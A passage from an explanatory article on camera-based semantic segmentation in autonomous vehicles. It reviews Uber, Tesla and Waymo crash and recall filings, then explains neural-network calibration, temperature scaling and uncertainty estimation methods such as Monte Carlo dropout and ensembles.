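Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its emergency braking system would have performed if Uber's software had not switched it off. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were assessing their own products, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Still, Volvo's simulation suggests that an independent safety system could have made up for the unstable label. Uber has since kept Volvo's system active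 during automated driving.

### Tesla: cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and that the driver has to supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras no longer provide a usable view and warn the driver. This is a runtime monitor, a component that checks perception while the vehicle drives.

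NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine by March 2026, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the collision. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

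A vehicle ahead is one of the most familiar objects a driving system has to recognise, so these cases resemble a domain shift caused by glare or dust. The monitor failed in the same conditions, so the driver had little or no warning.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla installed the update or which vehicles have it. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla claimed that a breakthrough in processing camera signals eliminates the problem with glare.

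NHTSA has not established a defect. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, describes this as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. According to this second-hand account, NHTSA asked Tesla in July for all material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", and also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is right, NHTSA is examining both whether the monitor detects poor visibility and whether drivers notice its warnings.

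### Gates and chains: an unusual object, or a wrong response

Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. A chain across a driveway covers few pixels and belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so it resembles the small unknown objects that are hardest to detect. But Waymo's vehicles also carry lidar, so a weak camera model alone would not explain the collisions.

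In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the 16 barrier collisions to how its vehicles detected the barriers or how they responded to them. Waymo does not say how many collisions fall into each group, and the form lists the cause as "not reported". The software may therefore have detected the barrier correctly in some of the collisions.

NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. Waymo says it already knew of the problem and was working on new software, which it released that November and installed across the fleet by 26 December. The last collision on the list happened on 11 December, during the rollout. Waymo says the new version made such collisions significantly less likely but gives no figure. In May 2025 it formally recalled the old software, which had run on 1,212 vehicles.

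### Poles, floodwater and school buses: detected but misjudged

Some recalls document detections that did not lead to the right action. In May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Poles are one of the classes in both Cityscapes and CamVid, so this was not an unusual object. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

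- the pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface;
- the perception system gave it a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do;
- it was in the vehicle's intended path;
- there was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

The software must have detected the pole, because it gave the pole a score. Even if a segmentation model had labelled every pixel correctly, the vehicle might still have hit the pole. Waymo updated the software in all 672 vehicles and added hard road edges around poles to the map, so each safeguard can now compensate if the other fails.

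Floodwater led to a similar error in April 2026. An unoccupied Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo identifies slowing without stopping as the defect. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, but did not change the perception system. Waymo was still developing a permanent solution in May.

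School buses in the United States flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other traffic has to wait. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus drove on before the signals ended. The vehicles had therefore responded to the bus at first, but it is unclear whether they then stopped detecting the signals or drove on despite detecting them.

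The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a vehicle stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated all affected vehicles by November 2025, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened later. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has improved its software considerably and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though citations count only the violations that the authorities penalised.

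### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's construction-zone recall of 2026 involved missed detections and possibly wrong priorities. In April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo says the vehicles did not recognise the signs. On a single day in May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software in these seven vehicles may have failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

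A construction zone is also hard to describe as a segmentation task. A model may label each cone correctly, but the vehicle also has to detect that a row of cones closes the lane behind it. The arrangement of the cones defines the zone, and a label map has no class for that arrangement.

Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software of all its driverless vehicles by the end of June. The new version recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may be in one.

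The problem returned in November, when California's vehicle authority barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a fix. It reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

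A second recall, filed the same day, concerns how vehicles respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a crash in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles. If the software dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already gathered. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November.

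### Why an accident rarely isolates one model

Uber's test vehicle had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software fused their data before classifying an object. Even with the complete records, the NTSB could describe the fused result but could not evaluate any camera model on its own. Waymo's filings contain much less information. None of the recall reports discussed here explains the cause in the field provided for it, and none includes the output of a perception model. Because FSD is an end-to-end system, it does not have to produce a label map.

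The documents also cover only errors with visible consequences. If a segmentation model labels a pallet as road and the lidar stops the vehicle, nobody has to file a report. The cases therefore can't show how often segmentation fails on the road or which kind of failure is most common. They do show that a fix outside the model can work. For instance, a hard edge on the map can keep a vehicle from hitting a pole when its perception system underrates the danger.

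In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Until they publish their findings, the crash can't be attributed to perception, planning or circumstances in which no driver could have avoided it.

### How do crash rates compare with those of human drivers?

A list of recalls gives no sense of proportion, because it leaves out the miles that passed without incident. Waymo claims that its vehicles do better than statistically comparable human drivers and cause drastically fewer injuries, as The Straits Times reports. Such comparisons divide the number of crashes by the distance driven:

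$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{\text{robotaxi crashes} / \text{robotaxi miles}}{\text{human crashes} / \text{human miles}}$$

A ratio of 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes per mile. The result depends heavily on which crashes and which miles go into it.

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, another vehicle struck the test vehicle in 33 of them, and the test vehicle struck something in only two. Counting all 37 would make the software look dangerous, but counting only those two could understate its faults, since a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles invites rear-end collisions. Comparisons with human drivers are fairer when limited to injury crashes, because people don't report every minor scrape, whereas a company can log each one automatically.

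Companies don't always have complete records either. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes some may be missing from the count. A low crash rate for FSD would also reflect the driver's interventions, so it couldn't be compared directly with a driverless taxi's.

Comparisons of robotaxi and human crash rates depend on which miles are counted. Since April 2026, Waymo has kept its vehicles off certain roads when flooding is likely. Human drivers still use those roads, so a comparison makes the robotaxis look better than they are unless the analyst removes the same roads and weather from the human figures. The same applies to freeways, which Waymo has repeatedly stopped using. A crash rate accumulated over several years also mixes software versions, some of which Waymo has since recalled.

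**How many miles are enough.** Suppose human drivers on comparable roads have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. Waymo has reported more than 200 million driverless miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 200 injury crashes over that distance, give or take about 14 by chance, and about two fatal crashes. A robotaxi fleet with 100 injury crashes would clearly be safer by that measure.

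For fatal crashes, the expected number would be only 2. If such crashes occur independently, the probability of having none at all is

$$P(0) = e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would thus have about a one in seven chance of a perfect record. Uber's fleet in Tempe is an extreme case. It had completed its 11.2-mile test loop about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, or around 560,000 miles, which is far too few to estimate the risk of a death.

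Crash rates also omit errors that don't lead to a crash. The vehicles that passed school buses in Austin broke a rule that protects children, and those that drove in closed freeway lanes could have hit workers or machinery, but such errors count only if the vehicle hits something. A more basic problem for judging perception is that the crash rate reflects the camera models together with lidar, maps, planning and the choice of roads. A fleet can have few crashes even if its segmentation model often mislabels pixels, as long as the rest of the vehicle catches the errors.

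## Why are models confident when they are wrong?

A vehicle can deal with a wrong label more easily if the segmentation model gives it low confidence, but often the model gives it high confidence. For example, it may label snow-covered pavement as road and report 95% confidence. These confident errors become more common in the same conditions that reduce accuracy. They result from how developers train the networks, and developers can only partly correct the overconfidence afterwards.

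### How training drives up confidence

The cross-entropy loss for a pixel shrinks as the probability of the annotated class approaches 100% but never reaches zero, so training keeps raising that probability even for pixels the model already classifies correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

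The network doesn't have to learn anything new about the images to do this. Making the logits larger is enough. Take the earlier example of a pixel with logits of 3, 1 and 0 for road, person and car, and double them:

| Logits | Probability of road | Loss if it is road | Loss if it is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 84.4% | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 98.0% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Doubling the logits raises the model's confidence that the pixel is road from 84% to 98%. This reduces the loss by 0.15 if the pixel is road and increases it by 1.85 if it is a person, so the average loss falls as long as fewer than about 7.5% of such pixels are people. A large network may stay well below this limit on its training images. But if 15% of such pixels in new images are people, a confidence of 84% would be about right and 98% is far too high.

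Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy loss got worse because its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

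The loss doesn't lower confidence on unfamiliar images either, because training computes it only from the labelled pixels of the training set. For Cityscapes, these show daytime streets without heavy rain or snow. A network could report 99% confidence for every pixel at night without increasing its training loss, because the training set has no night images. The final layer turns the features of a dark image into logits in the same way as any others. If a wet wall produces features like those of asphalt, the network labels it as road with high confidence. Unusual features may also produce logits that lie close together, which lowers confidence, but training does not ensure this.

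### Calibration and its average error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the pixels it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. With $\hat{y}$ as the predicted class, $y$ as the correct one and $\hat{p}$ as the confidence:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

To test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. For a calibrated model, all points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins whose points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many pixels each bin contains.

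The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of all pixels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of pixels in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $n$ is the total number of pixels. Suppose 1,000 pixels fall into two bins:

| Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
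|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 |

The ECE is only 0.039, or 3.9%, even though the model is wrong about half of the pixels in the second bin, where its confidence is off by 30 points.

In street scenes the imbalance is much greater, because road, buildings and sky fill most of the image and are easy to label. Suppose people cover 5,000 of 1,000,000 pixels, and the model labels all 5,000 with 90% confidence but gets only half right. If its confidence matched its accuracy everywhere else, the ECE would be 0.2%.

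Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) therefore add two other measures in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. The first, the average calibration error, gives every non-empty bin the same weight and comes to 15.5% in the example with 1,000 pixels. It has the opposite weakness, since a bin with a handful of pixels counts as much as one with millions. The second accounts for how far pixels are from the nearest object border.

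*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ECE for each class and then averages the results, as mIoU does. Measured this way, a network trained and tested on Cityscapes had an ECE of 6.3%. De Jorge and colleagues instead pooled the pixels of all classes and found an ECE of only 1.1% to 1.9% for SegFormer-B5, which has the same encoder. The two networks also differ in their decoders and training, but the small classes probably account for much of the gap.

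A low ECE also doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If a model labels 95% of pixels correctly and gives every pixel a confidence of 95%, its ECE is zero, but the planner can't use those scores to find the 5% that are wrong.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct confidence after training. It divides all logits by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax function:

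$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 6, 2 and 0 become 3, 1 and 0 again, and the confidence drops from 98.0% to 84.4%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the pixel keeps its label and the mIoU doesn't change. The developer finds the temperature as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled images that the network has not seen in training. Kirscher and colleagues use 50 Cityscapes images and report that the results hardly change above 25.
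2. Run the trained network on them and store the logits.
3. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on these images.
4. Divide the logits of every new image by this $T$.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best temperature is typically above 1 because networks are usually overconfident. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a matrix and can also change the predicted labels, increased the ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the small set of calibration images.

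A single temperature lowers the confidence of right and wrong labels alike. Using it also means assuming that new images resemble the calibration images. If the network is slightly overconfident by day and extremely so at night, a temperature fitted to daytime images is too low at night.

**A temperature for each cluster.** Gong and colleagues developed a version of temperature scaling for image classifiers that de Jorge and colleagues adapted to segmentation. The method clusters the calibration images by the features the network extracts from them, and finds the best temperature for each cluster. De Jorge and colleagues chose 16 clusters. For a new image, the method finds the cluster with the most similar features and divides all the image's logits by that cluster's temperature.

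**A temperature for each pixel.** Ding and colleagues designed local temperature scaling for segmentation. A small additional network takes the camera image and the logits and outputs a temperature for every pixel, which changes the pixel's confidence but not its label. The developer trains this network on the calibration images by minimising the cross-entropy loss and leaves the segmentation network unchanged. The small network can learn, for example, to assign higher temperatures near object borders, where labels are often wrong.

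Kirscher and colleagues found a flaw in the original design. Adding the same amount to all of a pixel's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change the temperature that the additional network sets. They fix this by giving the network the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw logits. Calibration methods unaffected by such shifts did better in most of their comparisons. Kirscher and colleagues acknowledge that detectors for unknown objects use the overall level of the logits, but argue that this level should affect calibration only if the developer models it explicitly.

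### The studies of 2021 and 2023

In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD100K, which contains American streets in varied weather and light. Pixel accuracy fell from 95.5% on Cityscapes to 83.9% on BDD100K, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.5% to 9.6%. If the network was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence fell by only about 4 points, from about 97% to 93%, while accuracy fell by 12.

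When Cygert and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the training images, the expected calibration error (ECE) on BDD100K dropped to 5.1%. Pixel accuracy rose to 89.4% at the same time, a gain slightly larger than the drop in ECE. Accuracy had moved closer to the network's already high confidence, so the ECE could have dropped without any fall in confidence.

In 2023, De Jorge and colleagues compared many more models, all trained on Cityscapes. These were the transformer networks SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and older networks based on ResNet with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The researchers split the Cityscapes validation cities into a calibration set and a test set, and also tested the models on IDD, which comes from India, and ACDC, which covers fog, night, rain and snow. They evaluated the models only on the 19 Cityscapes classes.

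The mIoU error (100% minus mIoU) was about twice as high on ACDC as on Cityscapes for the recent models and about three times as high for the ResNet models. The calibration error was about 40 times as high for all of them.

These factors somewhat exaggerate the contrast between accuracy and calibration. De Jorge and colleagues divided all errors by the lowest one on Cityscapes, and the lowest ECE there was well below 1%, so even a moderate ECE elsewhere produces a large factor. The absolute values, which they give for some models in an additional experiment on training settings, are easier to interpret:

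| Model | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on IDD | mIoU on ACDC | ECE on Cityscapes | ECE on IDD | ECE on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6% | 65.7% | 60.6% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 1.9% | 6.5% | 21.4% |
| Segmenter | 76.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.5% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 19.6% |

ConvNeXt's ECE grew to 25 times its starting value and SegFormer's to 11 times. An ECE of 20% still makes the confidence nearly useless as a probability. The move to India worsened calibration far less than bad weather and darkness did.

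#### Which temperature helped

A single temperature fitted on Cityscapes clearly improved calibration there, especially for SegFormer, but made little difference on IDD and ACDC.

The clusters added little when all calibration images came from Cityscapes. A night image then has no similar cluster, so it gets the temperature of a daytime one. Adding artificially recoloured images didn't reliably solve this. The method worked well only when the calibration set included labelled images from IDD and ACDC.

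De Jorge and colleagues also prove that separate temperatures can make the overall ECE worse even if they improve it in every group. Suppose two groups of equal size fall into the same confidence bin:

| | Daytime images: accuracy minus confidence | Night images: accuracy minus confidence | ECE of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +10 points | −10 points | 0% |
| After | −5 points | −5 points | 5% |

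The correction halved the gap in each group. The original ECE of zero was misleading because the two gaps cancelled each other out. A manufacturer who calculates a single ECE for day and night together can miss that the model is overconfident at night.

Local temperature scaling was the best method outside Cityscapes, even though its additional network was trained only on Cityscapes images. On ACDC, it gave some models a lower ECE than a single temperature fitted on ACDC. To find out why, de Jorge and colleagues gave the additional network either the camera image or the logits alone. The image was more useful on ACDC, which suggests that the network detected unfamiliar surroundings directly. On Indian roads, the network assigned high temperatures to auto-rickshaws and billboards, for which Cityscapes has no class. On Cityscapes, a single temperature worked best.

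#### Wrong pixels and unfamiliar images

De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether confidence separates right from wrong labels. They ranked the pixels by confidence and scored the ranking on a scale where a random order gets 0% and an order with all the wrong pixels at the bottom gets 100%. The ResNet models scored highest on Cityscapes, but the newer models scored highest on ACDC. Local temperature scaling improved the ranking considerably on ACDC because it lowers confidence more for some pixels than for others.

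The final test used each image's average confidence to distinguish Cityscapes images from IDD and ACDC images. The small ResNet-18 did best, and models with a higher mIoU generally did worse.

A robust model labels more of a foggy image correctly, so its confidence should fall less than a weaker model's. The ResNet-50 in the table has about the same ECE on ACDC as ConvNeXt but a much lower mIoU, so its confidence probably fell further. A perfectly robust and perfectly calibrated model would be equally confident on both kinds of image and would fail the test completely. The result therefore doesn't make ResNet-18 the safer choice for a vehicle, although a small network of this kind could serve as a separate alarm for unfamiliar conditions.

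The models differed much less on individual pixels of unknown classes in IDD, such as rickshaws. Their AUROC was roughly between 70% and 80%, and Mask2Former did best.

### Newer results from 2024 to 2026

#### Calibration without labels from the new conditions

Local temperature scaling needs labelled images. Li and colleagues developed DA-Cal for unsupervised adaptation, where there are no labelled images from the new conditions. In this setting, a student network is trained on labels produced by a teacher network, so the teacher's misplaced confidence also affects the training.

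DA-Cal also uses a small network that chooses a temperature for each pixel. Since it can't compare the result with correct labels for fog or snow, it judges the temperatures by what a student learns from them:

1. The small network chooses temperatures, and DA-Cal uses them to correct the teacher's probabilities.
2. A temporary copy of the student takes one training step with these probabilities as its target.
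3. DA-Cal tests the copy on images that combine parts of Cityscapes, with human labels, and parts of the new images, with the teacher's labels.
4. It adjusts the small network so that the next copy will have a lower loss on such images.
5. The real student then learns from both the teacher's labels and the corrected probabilities.

Li and colleagues justify this with an experiment on adapting a model from computer-game images to Cityscapes. When the student learned from the teacher's uncorrected probabilities instead of its labels, mIoU fell from 68.3% to 61.3%. They argue that calibrated probabilities would, on average, teach the student as well as labels do, so poor calibration must have caused the drop. This equivalence strictly applies to labels drawn at random according to the true probabilities, whereas the teacher always chooses the most probable class. But correcting the probabilities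 raised mIoU to 67.5%, so poor calibration explains most of the drop.

This is the ECE on ACDC for three adaptation methods, averaged over the classes:

| | DAFormer | MIC | DiDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Cityscapes | 32.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Adapted, without calibration | 22.8% | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| Single temperature from Cityscapes | 20.2% | 15.7% | 15.0% |
| Local temperatures from Cityscapes | 19.3% | 14.9% | – |
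| DA-Cal | 12.2% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained with ACDC labels | 12.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Adaptation alone reduced the ECE considerably, presumably in large part because accuracy rose. DA-Cal then brought the ECE close to the values achieved with human labels. For DAFormer on the computer-game images, DA-Cal increased the training time from 16.2 to 22.5 hours.

The table also weakens the 2023 finding by de Jorge and colleagues that local temperatures had a marked advantage over a single one on ACDC. In the table, local temperatures fitted on Cityscapes were only about 1 point better. The adapted networks and the different way of calculating ECE may both contribute to the difference.

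#### Higher accuracy, fewer flagged errors

Semi-supervised training uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones from the same conditions. UniMatchV2, a leading method from 2025, first labels a slightly altered version of an unlabelled image and then trains the network to give a heavily altered version the same labels. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, compared it with ordinary supervised training on the labelled images alone. Both used the same DINOv2 encoder:

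| Labelled share of Cityscapes | Training | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels in the more uncertain half of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | Supervised | 78.8% | 2.0% | 79.4% |
| 1/30 | UniMatchV2 | 80.7% | 1.9% | 67.3% |
| 1/8 | Supervised | 82.9% | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| 1/8 | UniMatchV2 | 84.0% | 2.2% | 58.6% |
| 1/2 | Supervised | 84.6% | 1.1% | 69.8% |
| 1/2 | UniMatchV2 | 84.8% | 1.1% | 51.5% |

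UniMatchV2 was slightly more accurate than the supervised network and had about the same expected calibration error (ECE), but its uncertainty estimates flagged far fewer of the errors. With half of the labels, these estimates did barely better than the 50% that random values would give. In one area that the annotators had left unlabelled, UniMatchV2 predicted several people with low uncertainty, while the supervised network's predictions were noisy but had high uncertainty.

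Landgraf and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the two measures to the fact that ECE uses only the highest probability, while their uncertainty measure uses the probabilities of all classes. This is probably not the main reason, because when de Jorge and colleagues replaced the highest probability with a measure based on all classes, their results for finding wrong labels hardly changed. More likely, ECE fails to detect confident errors, as with the model that gives every pixel a confidence of 95%. Training may cause these errors, since a network that learns from its own confident labels also becomes more certain of the wrong ones.

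In synthetic fog and rain, UniMatchV2 kept a higher mIoU than the supervised network, but just over 60% of its errors fell in the more uncertain half of its predictions, compared with about 85% for the supervised network. For a planner that relies on uncertainty to detect errors, an extra point of mIoU does not make up for that difference.

#### Why the DINOv2 models had a low ECE

The DINOv2 model that won the BRAVO challenge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 2.0% on altered and bad-weather images, even though Kerssies and colleagues had not calibrated it. This seems to contradict the finding that calibration gets much worse in new conditions.

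Part of the difference comes from the test images. De Jorge and colleagues' highest values come from ACDC, while BRAVO averages ACDC with four sets of artificially altered Cityscapes images. But SegFormer-B5 had an ECE of 30.7% on the same BRAVO images, so easier images can't be the whole explanation.

DINOv2's pre-training doesn't fully explain its good calibration either. DeiT III, which was pre-trained on ImageNet and is far less accurate, had an even lower ECE of 1.7%. It was often wrong, but its confidence was correspondingly low. Nor does a large pre-trained encoder guarantee good calibration, since the SAM2-based model of 2026 has one and its developers consider its confidence values insufficient.

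DeiT III and the winner both had a simple linear decoder, and the team trained them the same way. A DINOv2 model with the more elaborate Mask2Former decoder had an ECE of 5.0%, and de Jorge and colleagues had also found Mask2Former poorly calibrated on Cityscapes. Kerssies and colleagues trained the encoder with a learning rate one-tenth of the decoder's, which may have limited how much training could raise the logits, though they didn't test this separately.

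Training length seems to affect calibration less in bad conditions. When de Jorge and colleagues halved SegFormer-B5's training from 160,000 to 80,000 steps, its ECE on Cityscapes fell from 1.9% to 1.1%, but on ACDC it stayed at about 21%.

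## How is an uncertainty map made?

An uncertainty map starts from the class probabilities that a segmentation model computes for every pixel. The simplest methods reduce each pixel's probabilities from one run to a single number. Other methods process the same image several times, with one network or several, and measure how much the results differ. A few add an uncertainty output to the network, or compare a pixel's features with those of the training images.

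### Maps from a single run

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the highest class probability of a pixel and $p_{(2)}$ the second highest. Three measures are common:

$$u_{\text{conf}} = 1 - p_{(1)} \qquad\quad u_{\text{margin}} = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) \qquad\quad H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

The first is one minus the softmax confidence. The second is the measure that ICM uses to find uncertain patches. The third, predictive entropy, uses all the class probabilities and is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 100% and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, this maximum is 2.94 nats.

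Here are the three measures for the earlier example pixel and two others:

| Class probabilities | One minus confidence | Margin measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 50%, 48%, 2% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

The last two pixels have the same confidence, but the margin measure and entropy rank them in opposite order. The margin measure is higher when the top two classes have almost equal probabilities, as might happen along a kerb. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more classes.

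All three maps can be made without changing the training or running the model an extra time. But they use only the softmax probabilities, so they show low uncertainty wherever the model is confidently wrong.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Training gives a network one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. They would all produce nearly the same output for asphalt in daylight, which the training images show thousands of times. Nothing in training determines the output for a sofa on the road, so there it can vary from one set of weights to the next. A Bayesian neural network averages over all plausible weights $W$, given the training data $D$:

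$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with a limited number of random samples.

Dropout itself is a remedy for overfitting. In each training step, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, left it on:

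1. They trained the network with dropout, switching off each affected unit with a probability of 50%.
2. They ran the same image up to 50 times, with a new random selection of units each time.
3. They averaged the probabilities from all runs and gave each pixel the class with the highest average.
4. For every class, they calculated the variance of its probability across the runs. The mean of these variances is the pixel's value in the uncertainty map.

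The method adds no weights, but the network must be trained with dropout. On CamVid, the averaged output labelled more pixels correctly than the usual single run once it included about 6 runs, and adding runs stopped improving it after about 40.

Kendall and colleagues also tried measuring uncertainty by the share of runs that agree with the final label, which they call the variation ratio. The resulting maps had few values between certain and uncertain. Huang and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, one minus the highest average probability.

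DropConnect, a variant of dropout, switches off individual connections between units instead of whole units. *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on small photographs. DropConnect came within one standard deviation of its lowest error after 18 runs, while dropout needed 54. On Cityscapes, ENet, a compact network, reached an mIoU of 50.3% with DropConnect and 44.1% both with dropout and with neither method.

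**Samples from earlier video frames.** In a video, consecutive frames show mostly the same objects. Huang and colleagues therefore run each new frame only once, with dropout on, and combine the result with those of earlier frames:

$$P_t = \alpha\, O_t + (1-\alpha)\, W(P_{t-1})$$

$O_t$ is the output for the new frame, and $P_{t-1}$ is the combined output up to the previous frame. The function $W$ uses an estimate of the motion between the two frames to move each pixel's probabilities to where the same point of the scene appears in the new frame. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the average is about as steady as an equally weighted average of nine runs, if the runs are independent and the motion estimate is right.

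Fast objects often break the second condition. The software therefore moves the previous camera image in the same way and compares it with the new one. Wherever the two differ too much, it sets $\alpha$ to 0.7, which gives the new frame most of the weight. The estimate of disagreement there rests on the equivalent of only about two runs, so it is crudest around a cyclist who suddenly crosses the road.

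### Ensembles and sub-ensembles

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, trained five copies of HRNet that differed only in their random seed. Every image passes through all five, and the outputs are then averaged and compared as with dropout. Training takes five times as much computing, and the vehicle has to store and run five networks.

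A sub-ensemble takes less computing than a full ensemble because its members share one encoder and differ only in their decoders. Suppose the encoder accounts for 80% of a single model's computing. A sub-ensemble with five decoders then needs 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the computing of one model, compared with 5 times for a full ensemble of five. But all five decoders receive the same features, so if those features are misleading, the decoders may all make the same mistake, and the map then shows no disagreement.

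### Test-time augmentation

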